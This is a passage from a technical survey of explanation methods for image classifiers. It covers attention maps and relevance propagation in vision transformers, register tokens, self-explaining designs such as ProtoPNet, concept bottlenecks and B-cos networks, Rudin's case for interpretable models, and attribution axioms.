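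The published evidence for this shift is a few example images, so it doesn't show how often or how far cells move. The altered pixels also show one way to erase an activation, which may differ from what produced it. Still, the result is consistent with the size of the receptive fields.

FAME (Feature Activation Map Explanation) turns the same procedure into a heatmap method by lowering the class score instead of a cell's activations. It records how much each pixel changed and blurs the result. On a removal test where higher scores are better, FAME scored 0.43 and Grad-CAM 0.27 after the top 10% of pixels were removed. At 50%, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, with 2.26 against 2.17. FAME looks for pixels that lower the score when changed, so one would expect it to do well on such a test. The repeated steps make it slow, and Zhang and Günther have so far tested it only on convolutional networks.

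### Adding words to the map

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *TextCAM* that a heatmap reveals little about the kind of evidence a classifier uses. They compared two classifiers that shared all their layers except the last, one distinguishing cubes from balls and the other red from blue. The classifiers' Grad-CAM maps for the same picture were almost identical, since both highlighted the object.

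TextCAM uses the weights from Grad-CAM or a similar method to choose words. For each feature map, it collects the training images with the strongest and weakest responses. It represents them with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space, and finds the direction in that space that best separates the two groups. It then adds up these directions, using the class weights and the strength of each feature map's response, and selects words that match the total.

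For a blue cube, TextCAM's top word was "cube" for the shape classifier and "blue" for the colour classifier. The top word was correct for all 100 test images per classifier, though TextCAM had only six words to choose from. TextCAM infers the meaning of a feature map from whole images, so with a larger vocabulary it could pick a word for something that tends to appear alongside the real pattern.

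Zhao and colleagues also trained a shape classifier on images where colour strongly predicted shape, for example with 90% of cubes in blue. Switching off the 175 of its 2,048 feature channels most closely tied to colour raised its accuracy on colour-balanced images from 75.7% to 84.3%. The Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, although the classifier now relied on different evidence. However, the researchers found these channels with a separate colour classifier, so the improvement does not show that TextCAM's words can locate such a fault.

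## Attention maps in vision transformers

Every layer of a vision transformer computes attention weights from the class token to the image patches. Arranging these weights by patch position gives a small grid that can be laid over the image like a heatmap. But the weights describe only one step of the model's computation, and most of the methods in this section try to account for the other steps.

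Class activation maps don't transfer directly to vision transformers. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that the label depends only on the final class token, so the gradient of the class score is zero for every final patch token. Grad-CAM would therefore give those tokens zero weight. Information from the patches reaches the class token earlier in the network, through attention.

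### What an attention weight leaves out

A self-attention layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens, and a function called softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The token then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight:

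Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ × vⱼ

Here qᵢ is the query of the receiving token i, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, d is the dimension of the query, and Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight. Each layer has several heads that perform this computation in parallel, each with its own matrices.

The weight comes from the query and the keys alone, but what the token receives also depends on the values. Suppose, as an invented example, that a transformer has one layer with one head, and that the class scores depend directly on what the class token receives from three patches:

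| Patch | Attention weight | Value's effect on "husky" | Contribution to "husky" | Value's effect on "shih-tzu" | Contribution to "shih-tzu" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ear | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Ribbon | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |

The attention map is brightest on the wall, which contributed nothing to either class. It marks the ribbon as somewhat important but doesn't show that the ribbon counted against "husky". The map is also the same for both classes.

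Real transformers also have a residual path, which adds each token's previous content to what it receives through attention. A class token can therefore stay much the same even if it gives one patch a large attention weight. After each attention step, a small network transforms every token separately, and later layers determine how much the result affects a given class.

### Raw attention and rollout

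The simplest map, raw attention, uses the class token's attention weights in the last layer, usually averaged over the heads. Its weakness is that a patch token in the last layer already contains information from other patches.

Attention rollout traces the weights back to the original patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer and represent the residual path by mixing the attention matrix A equally with the identity matrix I, in which every token draws only on itself. They then multiply the mixed matrices from the last layer down to the first:

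Â = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × I

Rollout = Â(last) × … × Â(first)

In the smallest possible case, a transformer has two layers, one class token and one patch. In both layers, the class token gives itself a weight of 0.6 and the patch 0.4, while the patch gives the class token 0.2 and itself 0.8:

| Matrix | Class token's row | Patch's row |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in each layer | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| After mixing with the identity | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.9 |
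| Product of the two layers | 0.66, 0.34 | 0.17, 0.83 |

The patch gets 0.34 of the class token's row, the sum of two routes. In the first, information passes from the patch to the class token in the first layer and stays there in the second, which contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In the other, it stays in the patch in the first layer and passes to the class token in the second, which contributes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

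Rollout does not use a class score, so the patch gets 0.34 for every class. Weighting attention and the residual path equally is also a simplification, because the residual path may carry much more or less than half of a token's content.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language model that predicted whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and compared the effect with the attention scores. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger, pretrained model that judged the sentiment of sentences, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

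How attention heads are combined can change a map's appearance more than its measured quality. In *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*, Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) applied rollout to a chest X-ray classifier. Averaging the heads highlighted nearly the whole image, with a complexity score of 0.93. Taking the strongest head for each entry and discarding the lowest 99% of values left a few distinct spots and reduced the score to 0.16. Faithfulness hardly changed, at 0.11 and 0.10, so it gives a doctor no reason to trust one map more than the other.

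### Making the map depend on the class

Chefer and colleagues keep rollout's multiplication but replace the attention weights with numbers that depend on the chosen class:

1. Pass relevance back from the class score through all the layers, in the manner of LRP.
2. Calculate the gradient of the class score with respect to every attention weight.
3. Multiply each weight's relevance by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over the heads.
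4. Add the identity matrix for the residual path, multiply the layers together and read off the class token's row.

With R as the relevance and ∇A as the gradient, the matrix for one layer is:

Ā = I + average over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

The plus sign means negative values are set to zero. In the two-token example, suppose the product for the class token's link to the patch is, in both layers, 0.2 for "husky" and −0.2 for "shih-tzu", and every other product is zero. The patch then scores 0.4 for "husky" and 0 for "shih-tzu". The map now depends on the class, but a viewer can't tell that the patch counted against "shih-tzu".

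The residual path can make the first step unstable because it adds the attention output to a token's existing content. When the two nearly cancel out, their shares of the relevance become very large, as under the basic LRP rule. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two shares to keep them within bounds.

They then masked pixels in ImageNet photographs and measured the classifier's accuracy as more of each image disappeared:

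| Method | Most important pixels masked first (lower is better) | Least important pixels masked first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Chefer and colleagues, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Chefer and colleagues, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 |

Using only the last layer gave most of the improvement over raw attention, so the improvement came mainly from the gradient and relevance and much less from tracing routes through the network. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for gradient rollout, a simpler variant that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and omits the relevance. Adding the layers' matrices worked about as well as multiplying them.

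### AttnLRP

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) passes relevance all the way back to the input instead of using the rollout product. The ordinary LRP rules cover layers that multiply their inputs by fixed weights. Attention also applies a softmax to the scores and multiplies the resulting attention weights by the values, both of which depend on the image. AttnLRP adds a rule for each of these two operations.

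For the matrix product, the rule splits the relevance of each term equally between its two factors. If an attention weight of 0.3 and a value of 2 supply 0.6 of the output, and that 0.6 carries a relevance of 0.6, the weight and the value get 0.3 each. The reasoning is that the term would vanish if either factor were zero. With R(oⱼₚ) as the relevance of entry p of the output, the relevance of a weight is:

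R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ Aⱼᵢ × vᵢₚ × R(oⱼₚ) / (2 × oⱼₚ + ε)

For the softmax, with inputs xᵢ, outputs sᵢ and output relevances Rᵢ, the rule is:

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × Σⱼ Rⱼ)

A softmax turns inputs of 1 and 0 into outputs of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first output has all the relevance, a total of 1, the inputs receive about 0.27 and 0, and the remaining 0.73 goes to a hidden constant. Achtibat and colleagues consider this appropriate because a softmax produces positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero.

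*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same softmax rule from gradient times input, so the rule, like that method, depends on where zero lies. Raising both inputs by 1 leaves the softmax outputs unchanged but changes the relevances from 0.27 and 0 to 0.54 and −0.27.

An older variant, CP-LRP, avoids the problem by treating the attention weights as constants. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains that no relevance then passes through the softmax, so the values receive all of it. However, this means CP-LRP can't show why the class token attended to one patch rather than another.

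Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on a standard vision transformer by removing patches in both orders and measuring the area between the two curves, where a larger area is better:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random map | 0.01 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| CP-LRP with the ε-rule | 2.53 |
| Gradient rollout | 2.60 |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with the γ-rule | 6.19 |

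The γ-rule for ordinary linear layers reduces noise by favouring positive contributions. Adding it to CP-LRP raised the score by 3.53, while AttnLRP's attention rules added only 0.13 more. Most of the gain for this image classifier therefore came from a better rule for the layers outside the attention step. The attention rules made more difference on a language model that classified film reviews, where both methods used the ε-rule and AttnLRP scored 2.50 against CP-LRP's 1.72.

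### Keeping the evidence against a class

Several transformer methods discard negative values, as Grad-CAM does. *Attention Guided CAM* (AG-CAM; Leem and Seo, 2024) multiplies attention by its gradient and sets negative gradients to zero. It also replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, which rescales each score separately, because the softmax tended to produce isolated peaks on plain backgrounds.

BiCAM (bidirectional class activation mapping) keeps the signs. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, calculate for each patch j:

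BiCAMⱼ = Σ over layers and heads of αⱼ × (vⱼ · g)

Here αⱼ is the class token's attention weight for the patch, vⱼ is the patch's value, and g is the gradient of the class score with respect to what the class token receives. This is the product of weight and effect from the husky table, so for that small network an unsoftened BiCAM map would show 0 for the wall, 0.6 for the ear and −0.2 for the ribbon.

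In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, BiCAM marked the elephant as positive and the zebra as negative for the class "tusker", and the reverse for "zebra". Su and Luo caution that a negative value describes the effect of a very small change, so it doesn't establish that removing the zebra would raise the score for "tusker".

In tests that removed patches from ImageNet photographs, BiCAM scored 0.382 for faithfulness, AG-CAM 0.369, an LRP-based method from Chefer and colleagues 0.340, and rollout 0.269. BiCAM's lead over AG-CAM came entirely from the test that removed the least important patches first. AG-CAM was slightly better at identifying the most important patches. This makes sense because a method that discards negative values has trouble distinguishing patches that count against a class from patches that don't matter.

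BiCAM also departs from what the network computes. It softens the attention weights with a temperature of 2, instead of the network's own 1, and uses only the last two thirds of the layers. In tests on a second set of photographs, raising the temperature to 3 increased faithfulness from 0.463 to 0.490, and using all the layers increased it to 0.475. Both changes reduced the overlap with the labelled object, from 0.37 to 0.21 with the higher temperature and to 0.28 with all the layers. The published settings therefore outline objects better than these alternatives but reflect the model less faithfully.

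Another way to get signed maps is to explain a class's probability instead of its score. The probability falls when another class's score rises, so evidence for the other class becomes negative. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, extended this approach to Grad-CAM and gradient rollout on a vision transformer. The negative patches on these maps support competing classes, and may differ from the negative patches in BiCAM, which lower the chosen class's own score.

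### The dispute over attention as explanation

Natural language processing researchers debated whether attention explains a model's predictions before vision transformers became common. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that it does not in *Attention is not Explanation*, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. According to *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024), the critics assumed that attention weights should not conflict with other measures of importance, such as gradient-based rankings. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed different tests and argued that attention is interpretable in certain circumstances.

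Both papers studied text models, so neither settles the question for images. They also allow two meanings of "explain". An attention weight records exactly how the network mixed its tokens at one step, so it is faithful by construction in that limited sense. The weights do not necessarily rank patches by their influence on the label, but researchers can test whether they do by changing the image.

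Wu and colleagues ran such a test on three vision transformers. They sorted each image's pixels into ten groups by importance, replaced one group at a time with the image's average colour and recorded the fall in confidence. They then compared every pair of groups. If the group with the higher importance caused the larger fall, the difference in importance counted in the map's favour, and otherwise it counted against it. The final score runs from −1 to 1, and a random map should get 0:

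| Version of the attention map | Score |
|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.18 |
| All layers | 0.25 |
| Last layer, with gradients | 0.38 |
| All layers, with gradients | 0.46 |

Raw attention therefore contains only a little information about influence. Adding gradients, which make the map depend on the class, helped more than adding layers. This agrees with Chefer and colleagues' results from a different test.

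The tests agree less about other methods. CP-LRP with the ε-rule and gradient rollout scored almost the same in the comparison by Achtibat and colleagues (2.53 and 2.60), but on the score devised by Wu and colleagues, gradient rollout got 0.46 and CP-LRP only 0.02. This may be partly because the latter score uses the size of the importance values as well as their order. Raw attention does badly on both kinds of test, so the case against it is fairly strong, but neither test can establish a single best method.

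Evidence from medical images points the same way but is weaker. On 300 chest X-rays, Komorowski and colleagues measured a faithfulness correlation of 0.16 for the method of Chefer and colleagues, 0.10 for rollout and 0.07 for LIME. All three are low, and the scores varied more between images than between methods. The scoring also favored rollout, because the researchers ignored the sign of its correlations. They did this because rollout's maps are not specific to a class, but it meant that a map that ranked the regions backwards could still score well.

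### Bright patches in empty backgrounds

Attention maps from many large transformers have bright spots on blank sky or plain walls. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced the spots in DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, to about 2% of the patch tokens. These tokens had a norm, or vector length, roughly ten times the usual one. They appeared around the middle layers, mostly where a patch looked like its neighbours.

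Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what the high-norm tokens contained. The classifiers identified a token's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token but only 22.8% of the time from a high-norm one. High-norm tokens were better for recognising types of aircraft, with 79.1% accuracy compared with 17.1% for ordinary tokens. The researchers concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

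A bright spot on the sky can therefore be accurate but misleading. The class token does draw on the token at that position, but the information it takes from that token may have come from the aircraft.

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposes adding a few extra learned tokens, called registers, before training. The network can use them for storage and discards them at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible spots from the attention maps, but the paper used four. For DeiT-III, a transformer trained on labelled images, accuracy stayed at 84.7%. An algorithm that finds objects from DeiT-III's features improved from 11.7 to 27.1 on one dataset, although it got slightly worse with another model, OpenCLIP.

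These results concern finding objects, and a cleaner map is not necessarily a more complete explanation. The class token can still draw information from the registers, which do not correspond to any location in the image, so a map of the patches leaves out their contribution.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) shows how to move the spots without retraining. In one OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten neurons in one layer appeared to create the high-norm tokens. The researchers copied those neurons' strongest activation to a chosen token and set it to zero elsewhere, which let them place the spots anywhere, even in the shape of a heart. Moving the spots to an extra, untrained token cleaned up the attention maps and left DINOv2's accuracy at 86.3%.

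The stored information still matters to the network. When Jiang and colleagues switched the neurons off instead of moving their activity, the OpenCLIP model's accuracy fell by about 20%. Erasing the bright spots from a finished heatmap therefore hides a necessary part of the calculation.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirms that registers clean up DINOv2's attention maps, but finds that the original account doesn't apply to every model. In a smaller version of DINOv2, some tokens attracted very high attention without having a high norm, so checking norms alone can't rule out misleading spots. High-norm tokens also appeared in models with fewer than 300 million parameters, and a small OpenCLIP model had at least as many as a much larger one.

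The pattern changed again in Swin and PVT, two designs that process the image in stages. In one PVT model, position could be recovered perfectly from the high-norm tokens, whereas those in DINOv2 had lost this information. Neither design has a class token whose attention can be displayed, so Baxevanakis and colleagues averaged the attention that each token received from all the others. An attention map of a Swin network therefore shows a different quantity from one of a standard vision transformer, even if the two look alike.

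## Classifiers built to explain themselves

Limiting what a classifier can compute can avoid some of the mixing that makes attention maps hard to interpret. The designs in this section, which surveys classify as intrinsic or ante-hoc, each make one step of the computation readable. The other steps usually remain as opaque as in any deep network.

### Attention modules in convolutional networks

A convolutional classifier normally condenses the whole image into one list of numbers, g, and predicts the label from it. Jetley, Lord and colleagues (2018), in *Learn To Pay Attention*, used g only to set weights. Their module compares g with the local features ℓᵢ at each location i of a feature map, and a softmax turns the results into weights aᵢ. The final classifier receives only the weighted average:

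gₐ = Σᵢ aᵢ × ℓᵢ

The weights show each location's exact share of this average, but not what it contributed to a class. The last step is linear, so location i adds aᵢ × (w · ℓᵢ) to the score of a class with weights w, but the map displays only aᵢ. As with a transformer's attention weights, a bright location may have added nothing to the score, and the map is the same for every class. The layers that produce g and the local features also remain opaque.

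On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, attention modules at three layers reduced the error of a VGG network from 30.62% to 22.97%. *Reproduction Report on "Learn to Pay Attention"* (2018) replicated the classification results. However, the modified network had two extra convolutional layers and shrank its feature maps later in the network, so attention may not account for the whole improvement. Adding the modules to a ResNet made it slightly less accurate.

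Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Branch Network*, put the map in the middle of the network. A side branch produces one map per class, as in class activation mapping, and merges these into a single map M with values between 0 and 1. The network multiplies its features by 1 + M and passes them to ordinary layers, which predict the label.

The map gives the exact multiplier at each location, but the layers after it are opaque. A value of 1 doubles the features and a value of 0 leaves them unchanged, so the later layers could still base the label on a dark region.

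### BagNet

In a class activation map, each cell's contribution to the class score is exact, but the cell may depend on distant pixels. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a ResNet-50 with most 3 by 3 filters replaced by 1 by 1 filters, so each cell depends only on a small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier converts each square's features into evidence for every class, and the class score is the average of this evidence over all the squares.

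The heatmap therefore shows exactly how much each square contributed, but not why, because a deep network still processes the pixels within each square.

Brendel and Bethge used the maps to find some odd cues that BagNet relied on. It often recognised a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. It labelled a photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some cucumber pieces looked like apple.

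The design does not account for how the parts are arranged. Brendel and Bethge note that an image of five unconnected wheels would provide more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

Ordinary networks may rely on similar local evidence. When Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small patches that BagNet-33 ranked highest, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.291. It fell only to 0.379 when they masked the patches chosen by DeepLIFT, which had access to ResNet-50 itself.

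### One ProtoPNet prediction

Chen, Li and colleagues (*This Looks Like That*, 2018) built a classifier that compares parts of an image with learned examples called prototypes. Their bird classifier has ten prototypes for each of 200 species. During training, it replaces each prototype with the features of the most similar patch in the training photographs of its species, so every prototype corresponds to part of a real photograph.

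For a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the prediction works as follows:

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of features in each cell.
2. The network calculates the squared distance d² between each cell's features and a prototype, such as a woodpecker's head.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity, log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)], where ε is a small constant.
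4. It keeps the highest of the 49 similarities. The head prototype scores 6.499 and a wing prototype scores 4.392.
5. It multiplies each prototype's similarity by a weight for the class and adds up the results.

If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69, a distance of 0.01 gives 4.61 and a perfect match gives 9.21. The weights for a species' own prototypes start at 1 in training, and at that value the head and wing would together add 10.891 to the woodpecker's score. The weights for other species' prototypes start at −0.5. A final training stage adjusts all the weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so the label depends mostly on what the bird resembles.

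Anyone with the similarities and weights can recalculate the class score, so that part of the explanation is exact, but the convolutional layers that determine the similarities are opaque. Brendel and Bethge object that two images can have similar internal features without sharing anything a person would recognise. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) notes that noise and JPEG compression can corrupt the similarities. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate method to explain the prototypes.

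### Why the similarity map may mark the wrong pixels

Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph to show where a prototype matched. They display a prototype by drawing the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values in its enlarged map. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, so the rectangle covers at least that area even if the network used only a bird's beak.

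The rectangle may also be in the wrong place because, as with class activation maps, a cell's features can depend on pixels far from the patch beneath it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a cell above the woodpecker's head gets its features mainly from the red stripe below it:

| Change to the photograph | Similarity at that cell |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Cover the sky under the cell | 6 |
| Cover the red stripe | 1 |

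The enlarged map would highlight the sky, although the stripe produced the similarity. Zhang and Günther's face-recognition examples showed similar shifts. The prototype's picture is made with the same enlargement, so both the "this" and the "that" in the explanation could be misplaced.

Chen and colleagues found that the image patches closest to a prototype generally showed the same part, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. This suggests that the maps are often roughly right for birds but doesn't show which pixels produced the similarity.

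### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, made a network predict named concepts and then predict the label from those concepts alone. Their bird classifier uses 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and their model for grading arthritis in knee X-rays uses ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can correct that concept's value and the model will recalculate the grade. In simulations, such corrections substantially improved accuracy.

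They trained the two stages in three ways:

- **Independent:** the label predictor learns from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** the label predictor learns from the concepts that the first stage predicted.
- **Joint:** both stages learn together, minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error.

The bird model's label predictor is a single linear layer, so a user can calculate each concept's exact contribution to a species' score from the weights. The X-ray model uses a small three-layer network instead, so a user can test the effect of changing a concept but can't read its contribution from the weights.

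Both models get the concepts from the pixels in an opaque way, and a value called "black wings" may not depend on the wings. Koh and colleagues labelled every crow as having black wings if more than half of the crows in the bird data had them. A first stage that recognised a crow by its beak and reported black wings would then match the label every time, even when the wings were hidden.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post-hoc methods and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Those methods have faults, but the result fits how the birds were labelled.

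Labelling concepts is also expensive. Nguyen and colleagues describe later versions that avoid the labelling by using a model such as CLIP to compare each image with a written list of concepts. The concept values then depend on another opaque network.

### B-cos networks

An ordinary neuron's weighted sum, w · x, equals the length of its inputs x times the length of its weights w times the cosine of the angle between them. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, fix the length of w at 1 and raise the cosine to a power B:

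output = |x| × |cos|ᴮ × sign(cos) = |cos|ᴮ⁻¹ × (w · x)

The second form is an ordinary weighted sum with its weights scaled by a factor that depends on the input. Multiplying the layers' scaled weights together gives one table of weights, W(x), for the whole network. A pixel's contribution to a class is its value times its weight in W(x), and the contributions add up exactly to the network's output for that class.

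Böhle and colleagues point out that ReLU networks also reduce to one linear map per image, but that people usually can't interpret that map. B-cos networks differ in that a neuron reaches its maximum output only when its weights point in the same direction as its input, so training pushes the weights towards patterns in the images.

The network also receives each colour value together with its complement, for example r and 1 − r. A black pixel then has some nonzero values, so a black ball no longer disappears from the map.

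The map still leaves out how the image determined the weights. Take a neuron with weights of 1 and 0 and B = 2:

| Inputs | Cosine | Contribution of first input | Contribution of second input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 3 and 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The second input's contribution is zero in both cases, yet removing it raises the output from 1.8 to 3. The contributions divide up the output correctly, but they don't predict what would happen if a pixel changed.

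### A transformer with separate patches

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) removes the steps that mix patches in a transformer. In the resulting Hindered Transformer (HiT), patch tokens don't use information from each other, and the class token only adds up what it receives from them. The final class token is therefore a sum over patches and layers, and because the classifier is linear, so is the class score. HiT divides constants that belong to no patch equally among all patches.

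HiT's attention weights and the network that transforms each patch remain opaque. The weights depend on the class token, which contains information from other patches, so changing one patch can change another's contribution.

The standard HiT also averages neighbouring tokens in 2-by-2 blocks as it goes through the layers. The heatmap divides each block's credit equally among its four tokens, regardless of which one held the evidence, so its finest detail partly reflects this equal split. Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge that the map shows where the decision was made but not which features the network used.

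Another test compared HiT's own map with post-hoc maps of the same network by restoring regions of a blank image in order of importance. HiT's map scored 0.57, Grad-CAM 0.49 and an adapted version of rollout 0.40, where higher is better.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, who helped design ProtoPNet, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions instead of black boxes with post-hoc explanations. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user may not know which cases those are.

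Even an explanation that matches every prediction may rely on different features from the model it explains. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could match the model's predictions fairly well even if the model never used it. The explanation is also a second model, so anyone looking for a fault would have two models to check instead of one.

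Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her strongest evidence comes from structured data with meaningful features, not from images. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions.

Rudin also theorizes that if many different models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them is probably interpretable. Her main example for images is ProtoPNet.

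She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Applying either rule to image classifiers requires deciding which models count as interpretable and knowing how accurate they are.

### Accuracy compared with ordinary networks

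The table shows the percentage of images each model labelled correctly. For BagNet, an image counts as correct if the right label was among the model's top five predictions. ProtoPFormer is a vision transformer with added prototypes.

| Design | Images | Accuracy | Ordinary network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with attention modules (2018) | CIFAR-100 | 77.03 | 69.38 | +7.65 |
| Attention Branch Network on ResNet (2018) | ImageNet | 78.63 | 77.81 | +0.82 |
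| ProtoPNet on VGG19 (2018) | Cropped birds | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
| ProtoPNet on ResNet-152 (2018) | Cropped birds | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| BagNet-33 (2019) | ImageNet | 87.6 | 90.1 (VGG-16) | −2.5 |
| Concept bottleneck, joint (2020) | Birds | 80.1 | 82.5 | −2.4 |
| Concept bottleneck, independent (2020) | Birds | 76.0 | 82.5 | −6.5 |
| ProtoPFormer, small | Birds | 84.9 | 83.0 (DeiT-S) | +1.9 |
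| B-cos transformer, base size | ImageNet | 74.4 | 81.1 (DeiT-B) | −6.7 |
| HiT, base size (2025) | ImageNet | 75.0 | 81.1 (DeiT-B) | −6.1 |

Akhtar had trouble finding any study that rigorously shows a trade-off between explainability and performance. These results don't establish a general trade-off either. Some designs beat the ordinary network, and concept bottlenecks did slightly better than the standard model on the knee X-rays. Böhle and colleagues report that convolutional B-cos networks perform about as well on ImageNet as the networks they were adapted from.

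Particular constraints can still reduce accuracy considerably. HiT's training closely followed that of DeiT3, a newer ordinary transformer that reached 83.6%, so the fairest estimate of HiT's drop in accuracy is probably 8.6 points. In a more direct test, Jeanneret and colleagues replaced the averaging in a smaller HiT with convolutions that mix neighbouring patches. With the same amount of training, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 75.9%, but the patches were no longer separate. Incomplete training may also explain some of HiT's drop, because its accuracy was still improving with longer runs.

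Combining several of these networks can recover accuracy but makes the explanation longer. Three ProtoPNets together reached 84.8% accuracy on the cropped bird images, close to some of the best networks of the time, though ordinary networks often improve when combined too. With three ProtoPNets, a user has 30 prototypes per species to examine instead of ten.

### Opaque features under a readable last stage

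Rudin describes ProtoPNet's explanations as the model's actual computations, but this is true only of the model's last stage. Akhtar notes that concept bottlenecks and similar designs make only the later layers interpretable. According to Wan and colleagues, research on interpreting the main feature extractor is still early and deals mostly with its top layers.

A doctor who learns that a shadow resembles a known tumour must therefore still trust the network's measure of resemblance. This is compatible with Rudin's position, since she treats interpretability as a matter of degree. But following her rule would often mean choosing a model whose explanation is exact only for its last stage over a black box with an approximate explanation, even though the model's earlier stages would be no clearer.

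Another problem with concept models is that a concept's value can carry information besides the concept. Suppose two species both have black wings, and the first stage gives "black wings" a probability of 0.95 for one and 0.85 for the other. The label predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart, although a person would read both values as "yes". Joint training can encourage this by adjusting the concept values to reduce the label error. Some of joint training's 4.1-point advantage over independent training on the birds may come from this extra information.

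*Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested newer concept models on images of robots, using a list of concepts that left out foot shape. Three of the designs pass extra image information to the label predictor. One of them, CEM, represents each concept by a list of numbers. In CEM, a separate classifier could recover the missing foot shape with 99% accuracy for robots with unseen foot types.

However, CEM made little use of this information, and none of the three designs outperformed an ordinary network even after perfect corrections to the listed concepts. The extra information may therefore have little effect, but a user who sees only the concept names can't tell when it affects the label.

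## What has been proved about attribution

Because self-explaining designs leave most of a network opaque, people still use post-hoc attribution, and researchers have tried to prove what it can guarantee. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to proofs because no experiment they could think of could separate three possible causes of a bad result: an artificial image, a faulty network and a faulty attribution method. They listed properties, or axioms, that an attribution method should have, and asked which methods have them.

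### The axioms

In the table, φᵢ(S) is the credit a method gives pixel i for the class score S, x is the image and x′ is the baseline.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The credits add up to the change in score from the baseline | Σᵢ φᵢ(S) = S(x) − S(x′) |
| Sensitivity (a) | If the image and baseline differ in one pixel and score differently, that pixel gets credit | If only xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ and S(x) ≠ S(x′), then φᵢ(S) ≠ 0 |
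| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A pixel that never affects the score gets no credit | If ∂S/∂xᵢ = 0 everywhere, then φᵢ(S) = 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same credits | If S = T everywhere, then φᵢ(S) = φᵢ(T) |
| Linearity | Credits for a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their credits | φᵢ(aS + bT) = aφᵢ(S) + bφᵢ(T) |
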